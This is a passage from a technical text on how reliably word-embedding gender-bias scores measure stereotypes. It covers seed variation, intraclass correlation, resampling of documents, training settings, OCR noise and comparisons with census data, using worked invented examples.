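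A researcher can fix the random choices made in training by always using the same seed. Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, call the result "faux reliability", because it replaces a random distortion with a fixed one. Published vectors have the same problem. Everyone who scores "nurse" in the Google News vectors gets the same number only because they all use the same training run.

A fixed seed can hide a method's randomness. Hellrich and Hahn recommend compressing a table of PMI values with a standard matrix calculation, which needs no random starting vectors. But one widely used program for doing this randomly skips some occurrences of common words, and it always used the same seed to choose them. Antoniak and Mimno (2018) removed that seed in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, and the method then gave the most variable similarities of the four they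 tested.

### Comparing runs without aligning them

Two runs on the same text produce very different coordinates, because a coordinate has no fixed meaning. Researchers who compare the vectors themselves first have to rotate one space to match the other. Projection scores don't need this step, because rotating a whole space leaves them unchanged. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and

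(Qw) · (Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = w · x

In the earlier two-dimensional example, she = (1, 2), he = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3), and "nurse" scored 1.41. Rotating all three vectors by a quarter turn gives (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−3, 1). The concept direction becomes (−1, −1)/√2, and "nurse" scores (3 − 1)/√2, which is still 1.41. Each run has to use its own concept direction, because scoring the rotated "nurse" on the original direction would give 2.83.

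Two runs can also differ by more than a rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that word2vec and GloVe fit only the products of word vectors with neighbour vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every neighbour vector therefore leaves the fit to the text unchanged, but it changes the products of word vectors with each other. In the example, "she" becomes (2, 2), "he" becomes (4, 1) and "nurse" becomes (2, 3). The score of "nurse" is now −0.45, on the men's side.

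So the fit to the text does not determine the score by itself. But runs with the same settings start from similarly small vectors and follow the same procedure, which probably leads them to similar solutions. Some of the agreement between seeds may therefore come from the training program rather than the text. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) discusses one remedy, a penalty on the lengths of both sets of vectors. This penalty rules out stretching and leaves only rotations, which don't affect the score.

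### The intraclass correlation

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied how bias scores vary with the seed. They trained SGNS and GloVe on three corpora: Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and a year of posts from each of the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians. For each combination of method and corpus, they trained 32 embeddings of 300 dimensions that differed only in their seed.

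Du and colleagues then scored words with 23 anchor pairs and three formulas: the difference of cosines, RIPA, and Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour-based measure. The target words came from two lists of occupations, a list of adjectives, a list of 10,000 common words, and the full vocabulary of each corpus. They gave positive scores to words that lean toward men, but reversing every sign would not change the reliability figures.

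Du and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure test-retest reliability, which is how well scores agree when the measurement is repeated. For each target word, the scores form a table with a row for each anchor pair and a column for each seed. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in the table comes from differences between anchor pairs that persist across seeds. They chose ICC(2,1), which estimates the reliability of a single run, because most researchers train only one. This form treats the seeds as a random sample of all possible seeds.

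With n rows and k columns, the formula is

ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / [R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E)]

R, C and E are mean squares, which measure three kinds of variation:

- R is k times the sum of the squared gaps between the row averages and the overall average, divided by n − 1.
- C is n times the sum of the squared gaps between the column averages and the overall average, divided by k − 1.
- E is the sum of the squared deviations that the row and column averages leave unexplained, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1).

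Here are some invented scores for one target word:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| woman/man | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| gal/guy | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

In this table R is 0.0193, C is 0.00023 and E is 0.00003, so

ICC = 0.01927 / (0.0193 + 0.00007 + 0.0002) = 0.98

This value is close to the maximum of 1, although different anchor pairs give the word scores with opposite signs. The average over the pairs, which is the score most researchers would report, is also almost twice as large with one seed (0.037) as with another (0.020).

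Now suppose the three pairs agree closely:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| woman/man | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| gal/guy | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

All the row and column averages are equal, so R and C are zero, while E is 0.00015. The ICC is −0.00015/0.00015, or −1. A true share of variation can't be negative, so a negative value only means that the rows show no consistent differences. Yet no score changes by more than 0.02, all nine lean toward women, and the average over the pairs is 0.11 with every seed.

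The ICC of a target word compares the noise between seeds with the differences between anchor pairs. A word can therefore get a high ICC because its score depends heavily on the anchors, which is a weakness. Researchers should also report the standard deviation of the final score across seeds and the number of runs in which that score is positive. The standard deviation is 0.009 in the first table and 0 in the second, and the score is positive in all three runs in both tables.

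The ICC is easier to interpret when calculated for an anchor pair. The rows are then target words, and a high value means that the differences between words persist across seeds.

### What changed between seeds

Most target words and most anchor pairs had an ICC above 0.6 with all three formulas. Du and colleagues cite a convention that rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and higher values as excellent. In SGNS vectors trained on WikiText-103, one of the 10,000 common words (0.01%) fell below 0.5, as did 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as boy/girl were usually more reliable than plural ones such as boys/girls.

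The figure of 0.1% doesn't show that the scores of rare words are precise. It is surprisingly low, since the vocabulary included words with as few as five occurrences, which provide very little evidence. But all 32 runs were trained on the same five sentences for such a word. If these happen to mention women, every run can give the word a similar score, however unrepresentative the sentences are. A rare word can also get a high ICC if its scores differ widely between anchor pairs.

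Du and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts whether a word's score is reliable. The strongest predictor was how little the word's vector moved between runs, after they rotated the spaces to match as closely as possible. This is almost inevitable, because a vector that stays in place relative to the other words will keep its score. More frequent words and words with shorter vectors also had more reliable scores, while the choice of formula made little difference.

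The training method accounted for 18% of the variation in reliability and the corpus for 1%. These percentages are rough because Du and colleagues compared only two methods and three corpora. They also don't show which method is better, because each program ran with its own default settings. The default window, for example, was 5 words for SGNS and 15 for GloVe.

### Agreement between formulas and between anchor pairs

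Each formula gave similar scores from one seed to the next, but the three formulas agreed poorly with one another. Du and colleagues averaged the scores over the 32 runs, then calculated an ICC with the formulas as columns in place of the seeds. The ICC was low for most words and anchor pairs. They conclude that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias.

The correlations between formulas were much higher, at 0.92 for the difference of cosines and RIPA, 0.90 for the difference of cosines and the neighbour-based measure, and 0.84 for RIPA and the neighbour-based measure. A correlation ignores differences in scale, but this form of the ICC does not:

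ICC(3,1) = (R − E) / [R + (s − 1)E]

where s is the number of formulas. Suppose one formula gives three anchor pairs the scores 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is only 0.38. The three formulas do have different natural scales. The neighbour-based measure runs from −1 to 1, differences of cosines are usually much smaller, and RIPA grows with the length of the target's vector. Unless one puts the scores on a common scale first, a low ICC may partly reflect these differences.

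The two statistics can also differ because the ICC of a single word compares formulas across anchor pairs, while a correlation across target words shows whether the formulas rank words similarly. For ranking occupations, the correlations are more relevant, and they are fairly reassuring. But even at a correlation of 0.84, one formula's scores leave about 30% of the variation in the other's unexplained, so a researcher should choose the formula before seeing the results. In the regression, the training method accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, and properties of the words for only 6%.

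Du and colleagues also measured internal consistency, meaning whether the items that make up one measure agree. They tested six lists of eight target words, for concepts such as mathematics, science and family, as well as the set of 23 anchor pairs. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha:

α = t/(t − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

where t is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances, and alpha is zero. Most values were above 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency. The result depended on the corpus, however. The mathematics words had high consistency in AskScience, but in AskHistorians their consistency was low and varied greatly with the method and formula.

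The result for the anchor pairs is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found, that different pairs often put the same profession on opposite sides, because alpha rises with the number of items. If all items have the same variance, alpha follows the same formula as the agreement between averaged directions, nρ/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is now the average correlation between items. With eight words, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation is 0.23. With 23 anchor pairs, a correlation of 0.09 is enough. An acceptable alpha therefore supports using the average of all 23 pairs, but individual pairs can still disagree widely.

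### Unstable neighbours

Nearest neighbours change between seeds much more than most bias scores appear to. Hellrich and Hahn trained SGNS three times on five-word sequences from English fiction published between 1900 and 1904. All three runs gave the same nearest neighbour for only 11% of words after one pass through the text, and for 40% after ten passes. For the common word "romantic", each run gave a different nearest neighbour: "lazzaroni" (a historical name for poor people in Naples), "fanciful" and "melancholies".

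The three runs agreed about equally well with human ratings of word similarity, a common test of embedding quality, even though their lists of neighbours differed. A good score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a second run would give the same neighbours.

In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018), Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the New York Times. The word "international" occurs 106 times in those articles, and on average two runs shared only four of its ten nearest neighbours.

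They also tried to predict stability for 2,521 words across seven corpora, three methods and several numbers of dimensions. GloVe was the most stable method, and word2vec was much less stable. Frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation, which seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that frequent words are more reliable. However, many of the comparisons were between embeddings trained on different texts or with different methods, which could hide the effect of frequency. The analysis also left out every word missing from any of the seven corpora, which would exclude many rare words.

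Neighbour lists are unstable because they depend on small differences in cosine. If several words have cosines of about 0.60 with "romantic", changes of 0.01 can reorder them all, while a projection score might change just as little. The neighbour-based bias measure avoids much of this instability, because one neighbour can replace another without changing the score if both lean toward the same gender. In the study by Du and colleagues, this measure used 100 neighbours and was about as reliable across seeds as the difference of cosines.

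Researchers still use neighbours as a preliminary check. For example, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) compares each word's 20 nearest neighbours across five SGNS runs before measuring gender and racial bias in historical texts. This is a sensible test of the embedding, but it can make a stable bias score look doubtful. Anyone with five runs can also calculate the bias score in each, which directly measures how much the score varies.

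### Resampling the documents

When the aim is to learn about the people who wrote a set of documents, those documents are only a sample of what they might have written, and some may be missing from the archive. Retraining with new seeds can't measure the resulting uncertainty, because every run uses the same documents.

Antoniak and Mimno's 2018 study separated these sources of variation by training embeddings in three ways:

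| Setting | Documents used in three runs | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ABC, ABC, ABC | the training method |
| Shuffled | ACB, BAC, CBA | the method and the order of documents |
| Bootstrap | BAA, CAB, BBB | the method and which documents are present |

To make a bootstrap sample, the researcher draws documents at random from the original corpus, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample has as many documents as the corpus. Some documents therefore appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.

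"Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities" used six corpora: two sections of the New York Times, two Reddit forums and the opinions of two American appeals courts. The study trained 50 embeddings for each combination of corpus, setting and method, and measured how much the cosines between 20 chosen words and the rest of the vocabulary varied. Shuffling the documents added little to the variation the method itself produced. Resampling them increased the variation for all four methods, though less for the compressed PMI table, which already varied a great deal.

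The differences were large enough to change a conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno list the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in seven runs of SGNS, trained on resampled opinions from one of the courts, and no word appears in all seven lists. One list would suggest that the judges connected pregnancy mainly with viability and abortion, and another that they connected it with prisons and family visits.

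Variation was greater in smaller corpora and when the researchers resampled whole documents instead of single sentences. A defendant's name may occur fifty times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so a resample of documents contains it either many times or not at all. Resampling sentences would hide this dependence on a single document. Similarly, if one journalist wrote a tenth of the articles in an archive, it may be better to resample journalists than articles.

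These results are for cosines between pairs of words. A bias score subtracts one set of cosines from another, which may cancel some of the variation, so each study needs to measure the effect of the seed on its own scores.

The method that is most stable across seeds may not be the most stable when the documents are resampled. GloVe was the most stable method in the comparison by Wendlandt and colleagues. But *Word Embeddings*, which trained 16 embeddings on resampled documents for each of several languages, found that GloVe embeddings differed from one another more than word2vec or FastText embeddings did. The two studies measured stability differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

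Hellrich and Hahn advise against training on samples of a corpus because the resulting embeddings agree poorly with one another. This is good advice for anyone who wants one usable embedding, but the poor agreement is also evidence of how much the results depend on particular documents. Resampling misses some uncertainty, though. Vallebueno and colleagues, comparing it with GloVe-V, note that a rare word's vector may vary little between resamples when many documents use the word in the same way, even if the vector fits the word's co-occurrence counts badly.

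Resampling is also slow, since each sample requires training a new embedding. Yrjänäinen and colleagues' method for SGNS instead draws many plausible sets of vectors from a statistical model of a single text. In simulations, about 90% of its 90% intervals contained the true probability of two words occurring together. They ran it on speeches from the US Congress with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, far fewer than most embeddings have. The model treats word pairs as independent observations, so it doesn't account for words that cluster in a few documents.

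Similar variation occurs in language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models after further training with three different seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, but averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fully trained models.

### Checking one score

An auditor who is examining one finished set of vectors doesn't need new runs. A researcher who wants to describe a text does need them, and can proceed as follows:

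1. Choose the target word, anchor words, formula and training settings before looking at any scores.
2. Train about 20 embeddings on the full text with different seeds. Build the concept direction separately in each and record the score.
3. Train at least 20 more on resampled documents, with a new seed each time. Keep the same vocabulary throughout, and note any resample in which the target or an anchor word is missing.
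4. To compare two words, subtract their scores within each run before calculating the spread, because both scores share that run's concept direction and its errors.
5. Report the average score, the standard deviation across seeds, the standard deviation across resamples, and the share of runs in which the score is positive. Give the results for each anchor pair as well as for their average.

The figure of 20 comes from Antoniak and Mimno, who found that about 20 resamples were enough to give stable averages. Twenty runs are also reasonable for estimating a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be up to 1.5 times the estimate from 20 runs, compared with 2.9 times for five runs and 6.3 times for three. The computation is manageable for corpora of moderate size. Du and colleagues used about 500 processor-hours to train all their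 embeddings, so 40 runs of the same size would take roughly 100 processor-hours.

Suppose "surgeon" has an average score of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds and 0.04 across resamples. The range within two standard deviations of the average is −0.08 to −0.04 across seeds, which makes the lean toward men look certain, but −0.14 to 0.02 across resamples, which includes zero. Training with more seeds would not narrow the second range much, because seeds contribute only 0.0001 of the 0.0016 variance across resamples. Averaging away all the variation between seeds would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.040 to 0.039.

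## How much do the training settings and the corpus matter?

Training settings can change a bias score as much as the choice of corpus does. A moderate change of settings usually keeps the target words in the same order but often changes the size of their scores, so raw scores from embeddings trained with different settings are not comparable.

### What each setting does

*Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) lists the choices built into word2vec and GloVe, including some that papers rarely mention.

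The window size is the greatest distance at which two words count as neighbours. In "the nurse said that she was late", "she" comes three words after "nurse", so a window of 2 misses the pair. With a window of 5, word2vec includes the pair 3/5 of the time on average, because it draws the actual width at random from 1 to 5. GloVe weights each pair by one divided by the distance, so this pair counts as 1/3 of an occurrence. A wider window picks up more pronouns from nearby clauses, including some that refer to other people.

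In a small corpus, a narrow window also leaves little data. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used 363 documents, which gave about 80 million word pairs with a window covering a whole document but only a few million with a window of 5. Even so, its results for SGNS and CBOW showed no clear trend as the window grew from 5 to 50, though they came from a measure unrelated to bias.

Subsampling removes some occurrences of common words. The probability of removal is

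1 − √(t/f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, which Levy and colleagues set at 0.00001. Pronouns lose most of their occurrences. In the Wikipedia corpus of 1.7 billion words used in the shuffling study, this formula would keep about 4% of "he" and 7% of "she". "He" would then be 1.8 times as common as "she" instead of 3.4 times, which matters because scores depend on the anchors' relative frequency.

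Word2vec randomly drops some occurrences of frequent words before it forms training pairs, so the remaining words move closer together and each context window covers more of the original text. Raising the minimum count has the same effect, although Levy and colleagues found that effect small in preliminary tests.

Drawing more random words per real neighbour gives a better estimate of what chance would produce. Smoothing raises word frequencies to the power 0.75 before the random draws. This lowers the PMI of rare neighbours, which counteracts PMI's tendency to exaggerate rare co-occurrences.

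Adding each word's neighbour vector to its word vector changes what a cosine measures. If w and c are a word's two vectors, both of length 1, the cosine between words x and y becomes

[w(x) · w(y) + c(x) · c(y) + w(x) · c(y) + c(x) · w(y)] / [2 √(w(x) · c(x) + 1) √(w(y) · c(y) + 1)]

The original GloVe program adds each word's context vector to its word vector, and word2vec normally does not. Adding them makes the similarity between two words depend on whether they appear near each other, as well as on whether they have similar neighbours. Sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she" therefore get more weight. A difference between the two programs' default outputs may come partly from this step.

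With more dimensions, the vectors can reproduce the PMI table more closely, so compression should create fewer indirect associations. More passes through the text give each vector more training steps, which matters most for rare words.

Levy and colleagues trained 672 sets of vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on human similarity ratings and analogies. The best settings improved results over a plain configuration by more than 6 points on average and by up to 15.7. On three of the six similarity tests, tuning helped more than using a corpus seven times as large. But these tests can't show which settings give the most accurate bias score, and the same setting could help on one test and hurt on another. Adding neighbour vectors changed the best SGNS result by anything from +2.2 to −7.5 points, depending on the test.

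### Dimensions compared with corpora

In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) tested bias scores by scoring professions with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. They compared embeddings by direct bias, the average absolute cosine between the professions and the gender direction.

The researchers trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors of various dimensions on 23,000 Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They also used published GloVe vectors from Twitter, from Wikipedia combined with news, and from two versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They separately compared 200-dimensional GloVe vectors from several Reddit forums.

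In the skip-gram vectors, the order of the professions was unstable at low dimensions but much more consistent from 128 dimensions upward. The size of the scores kept changing, with direct bias falling toward zero as the number of dimensions rose. Direct bias often varied more with the number of dimensions than with the corpus. Whether Twitter or Wikipedia had the higher direct bias also depended on the number of dimensions.

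Mirzaev and colleagues then resampled the anchor words and professions. At a fixed number of dimensions, this changed direct bias less than changing the number of dimensions had, but the variation was still large compared with the differences between forums. The politics forum appeared more biased than the pictures forum, but the difference was probably due to chance (p > 0.5). The programming forum was significantly more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001).

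The paper describes the measure as highly sensitive to hyperparameters in general, but its evidence is mostly about the number of dimensions. It reports no comparison of window sizes, negative samples or numbers of passes. The effect of dimensions also depends on the range tested, and would be smaller between 200 and 300 than between 25 and 300.

### Putting scores on one scale

Mirzaev and colleagues attribute the decline to the geometry of cosines. The average size of the cosine between random pairs of words also fell as they added dimensions. For completely random vectors in d dimensions, the average absolute cosine with a fixed direction is about √(2/(πd)):

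| Dimensions | Average absolute cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.080 |
| 300 | 0.046 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias of 0.08 in a 300-dimensional embedding. Random vectors would score the same in 100 dimensions and lower in 300, so adding dimensions can make an embedding look less biased without making a system that uses it any fairer.

Raw projection scores also grow with vector length, which can differ between training runs.

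One possible correction is to standardise each score against the vocabulary, by subtracting the mean score of all words and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. In an invented example, the vocabulary's cosines with the gender direction have a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in the first embedding, and a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the second.

| Word | 100 dimensions | Standardised | 300 dimensions | Standardised |
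|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.29 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| librarian | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| teacher | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| surgeon | −0.08 | −0.7 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| captain | −0.21 | −2.0 | −0.09 | −1.8 |

Standardising the scores shows that "nurse" is equally unusual in both embeddings, although its raw score is half as large in one as in the other. The embeddings also rank "teacher" and "surgeon" differently, and standardising can't remove that difference because it keeps the words in each embedding in the same order.

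Standardising the scores also removes overall differences in bias between corpora, which a researcher might want to measure. If every word's raw score were twice as large in one corpus as in another, the standardised scores would be identical. They can show which words have unusually high or low scores within a corpus, but not which corpus is more biased overall. The standard deviation should be computed over the same reference words in every embedding, because a lower minimum count would otherwise add noisy rare words and change it.

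The WEAT effect size is already standardised, though against the target words instead of the vocabulary, so it would stay constant if the number of dimensions affected only the scale. Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained CBOW and FastText on Wikipedia with seven different numbers of dimensions, from 20 to 1,000. In CBOW, the association of men's names with career and women's with family hardly changed, averaging 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The association of men with mathematics and women with the arts varied much more, averaging 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.49. Standardising is therefore enough to keep the score stable for some associations but not others. Rai and Awekar trained one model for each number of dimensions, so some of the variation may come from the random seed.

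*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that the magnitudes of effect sizes can be compared between embeddings, but that an effect size of zero doesn't mean there is no bias. For example, the effect size is zero if both groups of target words lean equally far toward women.

### Algorithms compared with corpora

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, compared algorithms on the same corpus and corpora with the same algorithm. These are some of their WEAT effect sizes, with an asterisk for results that were not significant:

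| Vectors | Names, career and family | White and Black names, pleasantness | Mathematics and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 1.78 | −0.36* | 1.28 |
| FastText, Wikipedia | 1.83 | −0.18* | 1.30 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| GloVe, tweets | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2* |

The algorithm mattered much more than the corpus for racial bias, but the corpus mattered more for mathematics and the arts. GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia associated white names with pleasant words, while CBOW embeddings trained on the same text showed no such association. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that FastText may be less sensitive to bias because it uses word parts, but that can't be the full explanation, because CBOW doesn't use word parts and gave similar results for names.

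The same algorithm can also give conflicting results on nominally the same source. Lauscher and Glavaš found an effect of 1.83 for career and family in FastText vectors from Wikipedia, whereas Rai and Awekar found an average of −0.49. The number of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the standard deviation across dimensions was only 0.30. The two studies used different copies of Wikipedia, and differences in how they prepared the text could also have contributed.

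### Text preparation and scanning errors

Text preparation affects which word forms share a vector. Lemmatising replaces each word with its dictionary form, so it merges "surgeon" and "surgeons", which Zhang and colleagues found on opposite sides of zero with the same anchors. Lemmatising matters more in languages whose nouns have grammatical gender. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compared original and lemmatised film subtitles in German, Spanish, Dutch and English, averaging ten embeddings for each version. As its title indicates, a noun's grammatical gender can influence these scores more than its topic does.

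Historical texts usually come from optical character recognition (OCR), which makes errors when it converts scanned pages into text. The software often reads the long s used by eighteenth-century printers as an f. This can turn the anchor "she" into "fhe", which makes "she" rarer in the corpus without affecting "he".

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, trained the same models on raw OCR text and on a corrected version. In French, where OCR got 19% of words wrong, the raw and corrected versions of the best models agreed on more than 80% of a word's neighbours within the nearest 5% of the vocabulary. In German, where 81% of words were wrong, they reached that level only within the nearest 55%. SGNS and CBOW were generally more resistant to errors than GloVe. Two runs on the corrected text would also differ somewhat, so OCR errors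 account for only part of the disagreement.

In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues tested training settings on Caribbean newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. With 100-dimensional SGNS vectors, raising the minimum count from 20 to 100 made nearest neighbours more stable, increasing their overlap between runs from 0.59 to 0.65. But the share of common misspellings that had the correct word among their five nearest neighbours fell from 64% to 48%, and many of the misspellings dropped out of the vocabulary. Splitting words into frequent fragments gave the most stable vectors (0.66) but matched only 37% of misspellings. The researchers chose the lower minimum count because it handled the text better, even though its vectors were less stable.

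Borenstein's thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, puts this corpus at about 200 million words, compared with 100 billion for Google's word2vec vectors. A small corpus has fewer correct examples to offset the errors. Borenstein also warns against treating every unusual spelling as an error. Converting African American Vernacular English to standard English, for instance, can remove information about the writers, so a researcher comparing communities might erase part of the difference under study.

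The amount of noise can also change between periods. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) checked corpora that researchers use to test measures of meaning change. It counted 2 OCR errors in the earlier German text and 68 in the later one, and 212 in the earlier Swedish text and 90 in the later one. Such differences can look like changes in how people used words.

### Corpora of different sizes

A smaller corpus usually gives noisier scores, which raises some summary measures and lowers others. Direct bias rises because it ignores the signs of the scores. For example, if noise varies the cosine of a word with no real lean by a standard deviation of 0.05, the word's average absolute cosine is about 0.04.

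Noise in the scores lowers the WEAT effect size because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator. If the averages of two groups are 0.10 apart and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is about 1.86. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces it to about 1.36, even though the averages stay the same.

Borenstein and colleagues found that the association of women with family rather than career grew over time in the Caribbean newspapers. Some of this increase could be due to less noise in the later data, because the last period had about four times as many issues as the first. Lauscher and Glavaš found small effects in Turkish and Croatian, which had the smallest Wikipedias of their seven languages. But effects were also small in German, which had a large Wikipedia, so corpus size can't explain the whole pattern.

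*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* trained a separate SGNS model for each year from 1900 to 1999. Model quality, judged by human similarity ratings, correlated strongly with the amount of text. The researchers kept the settings fixed, used only words that appeared in all 100 models, and excluded 1999 because its model was poor. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the word lists, but resampling them can't reveal errors caused by the amount of text.

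The scores for work words moved toward women by 0.00016 a year after the war, a total of about 0.008 by 1998. A small change in model quality could affect a shift that small, especially as the amount of text fell sharply from about 1970. But words for the home showed no significant trend, which is evidence against corpus size affecting all words in the same way.

Researchers can test the effect of corpus size directly by randomly sampling documents from each larger corpus to match the size of the smallest, then retraining with the same vocabulary. Repeating the draw several times shows how much the result depends on the sample. Van Loon and colleagues similarly used the same number of tweets from every metropolitan area. Corpora of equal size can still differ in how often the anchor words appear, so researchers need to check those frequencies separately.

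### A check for settings

A researcher can find out how much the settings matter by training embeddings with each combination in a small grid of them. The grid should contain only settings that are reasonable for the corpus, and the researcher should fix it before seeing any scores. Two window sizes, two numbers of dimensions and two algorithms make eight combinations, and five seeds for each make 40 training runs. Trying several anchor pairs needs no extra training. Valentini and colleagues used a larger grid to check that the effect of frequency persisted across settings.

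The first comparison is of how the embeddings rank the target words. Suppose the two embeddings in the invented table of occupations are two cells of the grid. They put nine of the ten pairs of words in the same order and differ on one, "teacher" and "surgeon", so Kendall's rank correlation is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. But two of the five words, or 40%, change sign, so researchers should report both figures. They should also report the signs of the raw scores, because subtracting the vocabulary's average moves the zero point.

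The next step is to split the variance of each word's score. Suppose the standardised averages for "surgeon", −0.7 and 0.2, came from these eight invented scores:

| Settings | Anchors | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dimensions | she/he | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| 100 dimensions | woman/man | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 300 dimensions | she/he | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 300 dimensions | woman/man | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The overall average is −0.25. The averages for the two settings each differ from it by 0.45, which contributes 0.45², or 0.2025, to the variance. The averages for the two anchor pairs differ from it by 0.55, contributing 0.3025. Within each row, the scores for the seeds differ from their average by 0.1, contributing 0.01. The remaining 0.0025 is there because the effect of the anchors differs slightly between settings.

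| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor pairs | 0.3025 | 58% |
| Settings | 0.2025 | 39% |
| Seeds | 0.0100 | 2% |
| Anchors and settings combined | 0.0025 | under 1% |

These shares are rough because there are only two values of each kind. They also depend on the grid. For example, adding a 20-dimensional embedding would probably raise the share for settings. A separate split for each target word is useful because an average over a list can hide large differences between words. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* found a lot of variance at the level of individual words.

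In this example, training with more seeds would barely help. The researcher should examine why the two anchor pairs give conflicting results and report that the lean of "surgeon" depends on the settings. Choosing the 100-dimensional embedding because it gives the expected answer would hide that uncertainty.

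## Does a stable score measure a real stereotype?

Across many words, bias scores often agree with employment figures and with what people believe, but a stable score can still be wrong about a single word. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is said to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that in the Google News vectors, Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour-based measure with the anchors "woman" and "man" put "bull" on the women's side. Anyone who repeats the calculation on those published vectors will get exactly the same wrong score, so the score for "bull" is reliable but not valid.

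Retraining an embedding can reveal an error that comes from one unlucky run, but finding an error that every run shares requires evidence from outside the embedding. Van Loon and colleagues averaged five runs for each metropolitan area, and their anti-Black scores still seem to have reflected the rarity of Black names more than hostility in the tweets.

### Occupations over a century

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared scores with the American census and old surveys. They used the Google News vectors for the present and nine embeddings for the past, each trained on American text from one decade of the twentieth century.

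Their score is a close relative of the projection score. They averaged the women's words into one vector, f, and the men's words into another, m, then measured how much closer an occupation w is to f than to m:

‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

If one squares both distances, the difference is

‖w − m‖² − ‖w − f‖² = 2 w · (f − m) + ‖m‖² − ‖f‖²

This is twice the dot product with the anchor difference, plus a constant that is the same for every occupation.

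The table shows how well the scores matched each kind of outside evidence. The correlation is the square root of r², which is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for.

| Compared with | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade 1910–1990 | at least 0.123 | at least 0.35 |
| Crowd workers' gender ratings of occupations | 0.655 | 0.81 |
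| Gender ratings of 230 adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933–1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |

Later papers sometimes confuse the two columns. For example, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports the first result as a correlation of 0.50.

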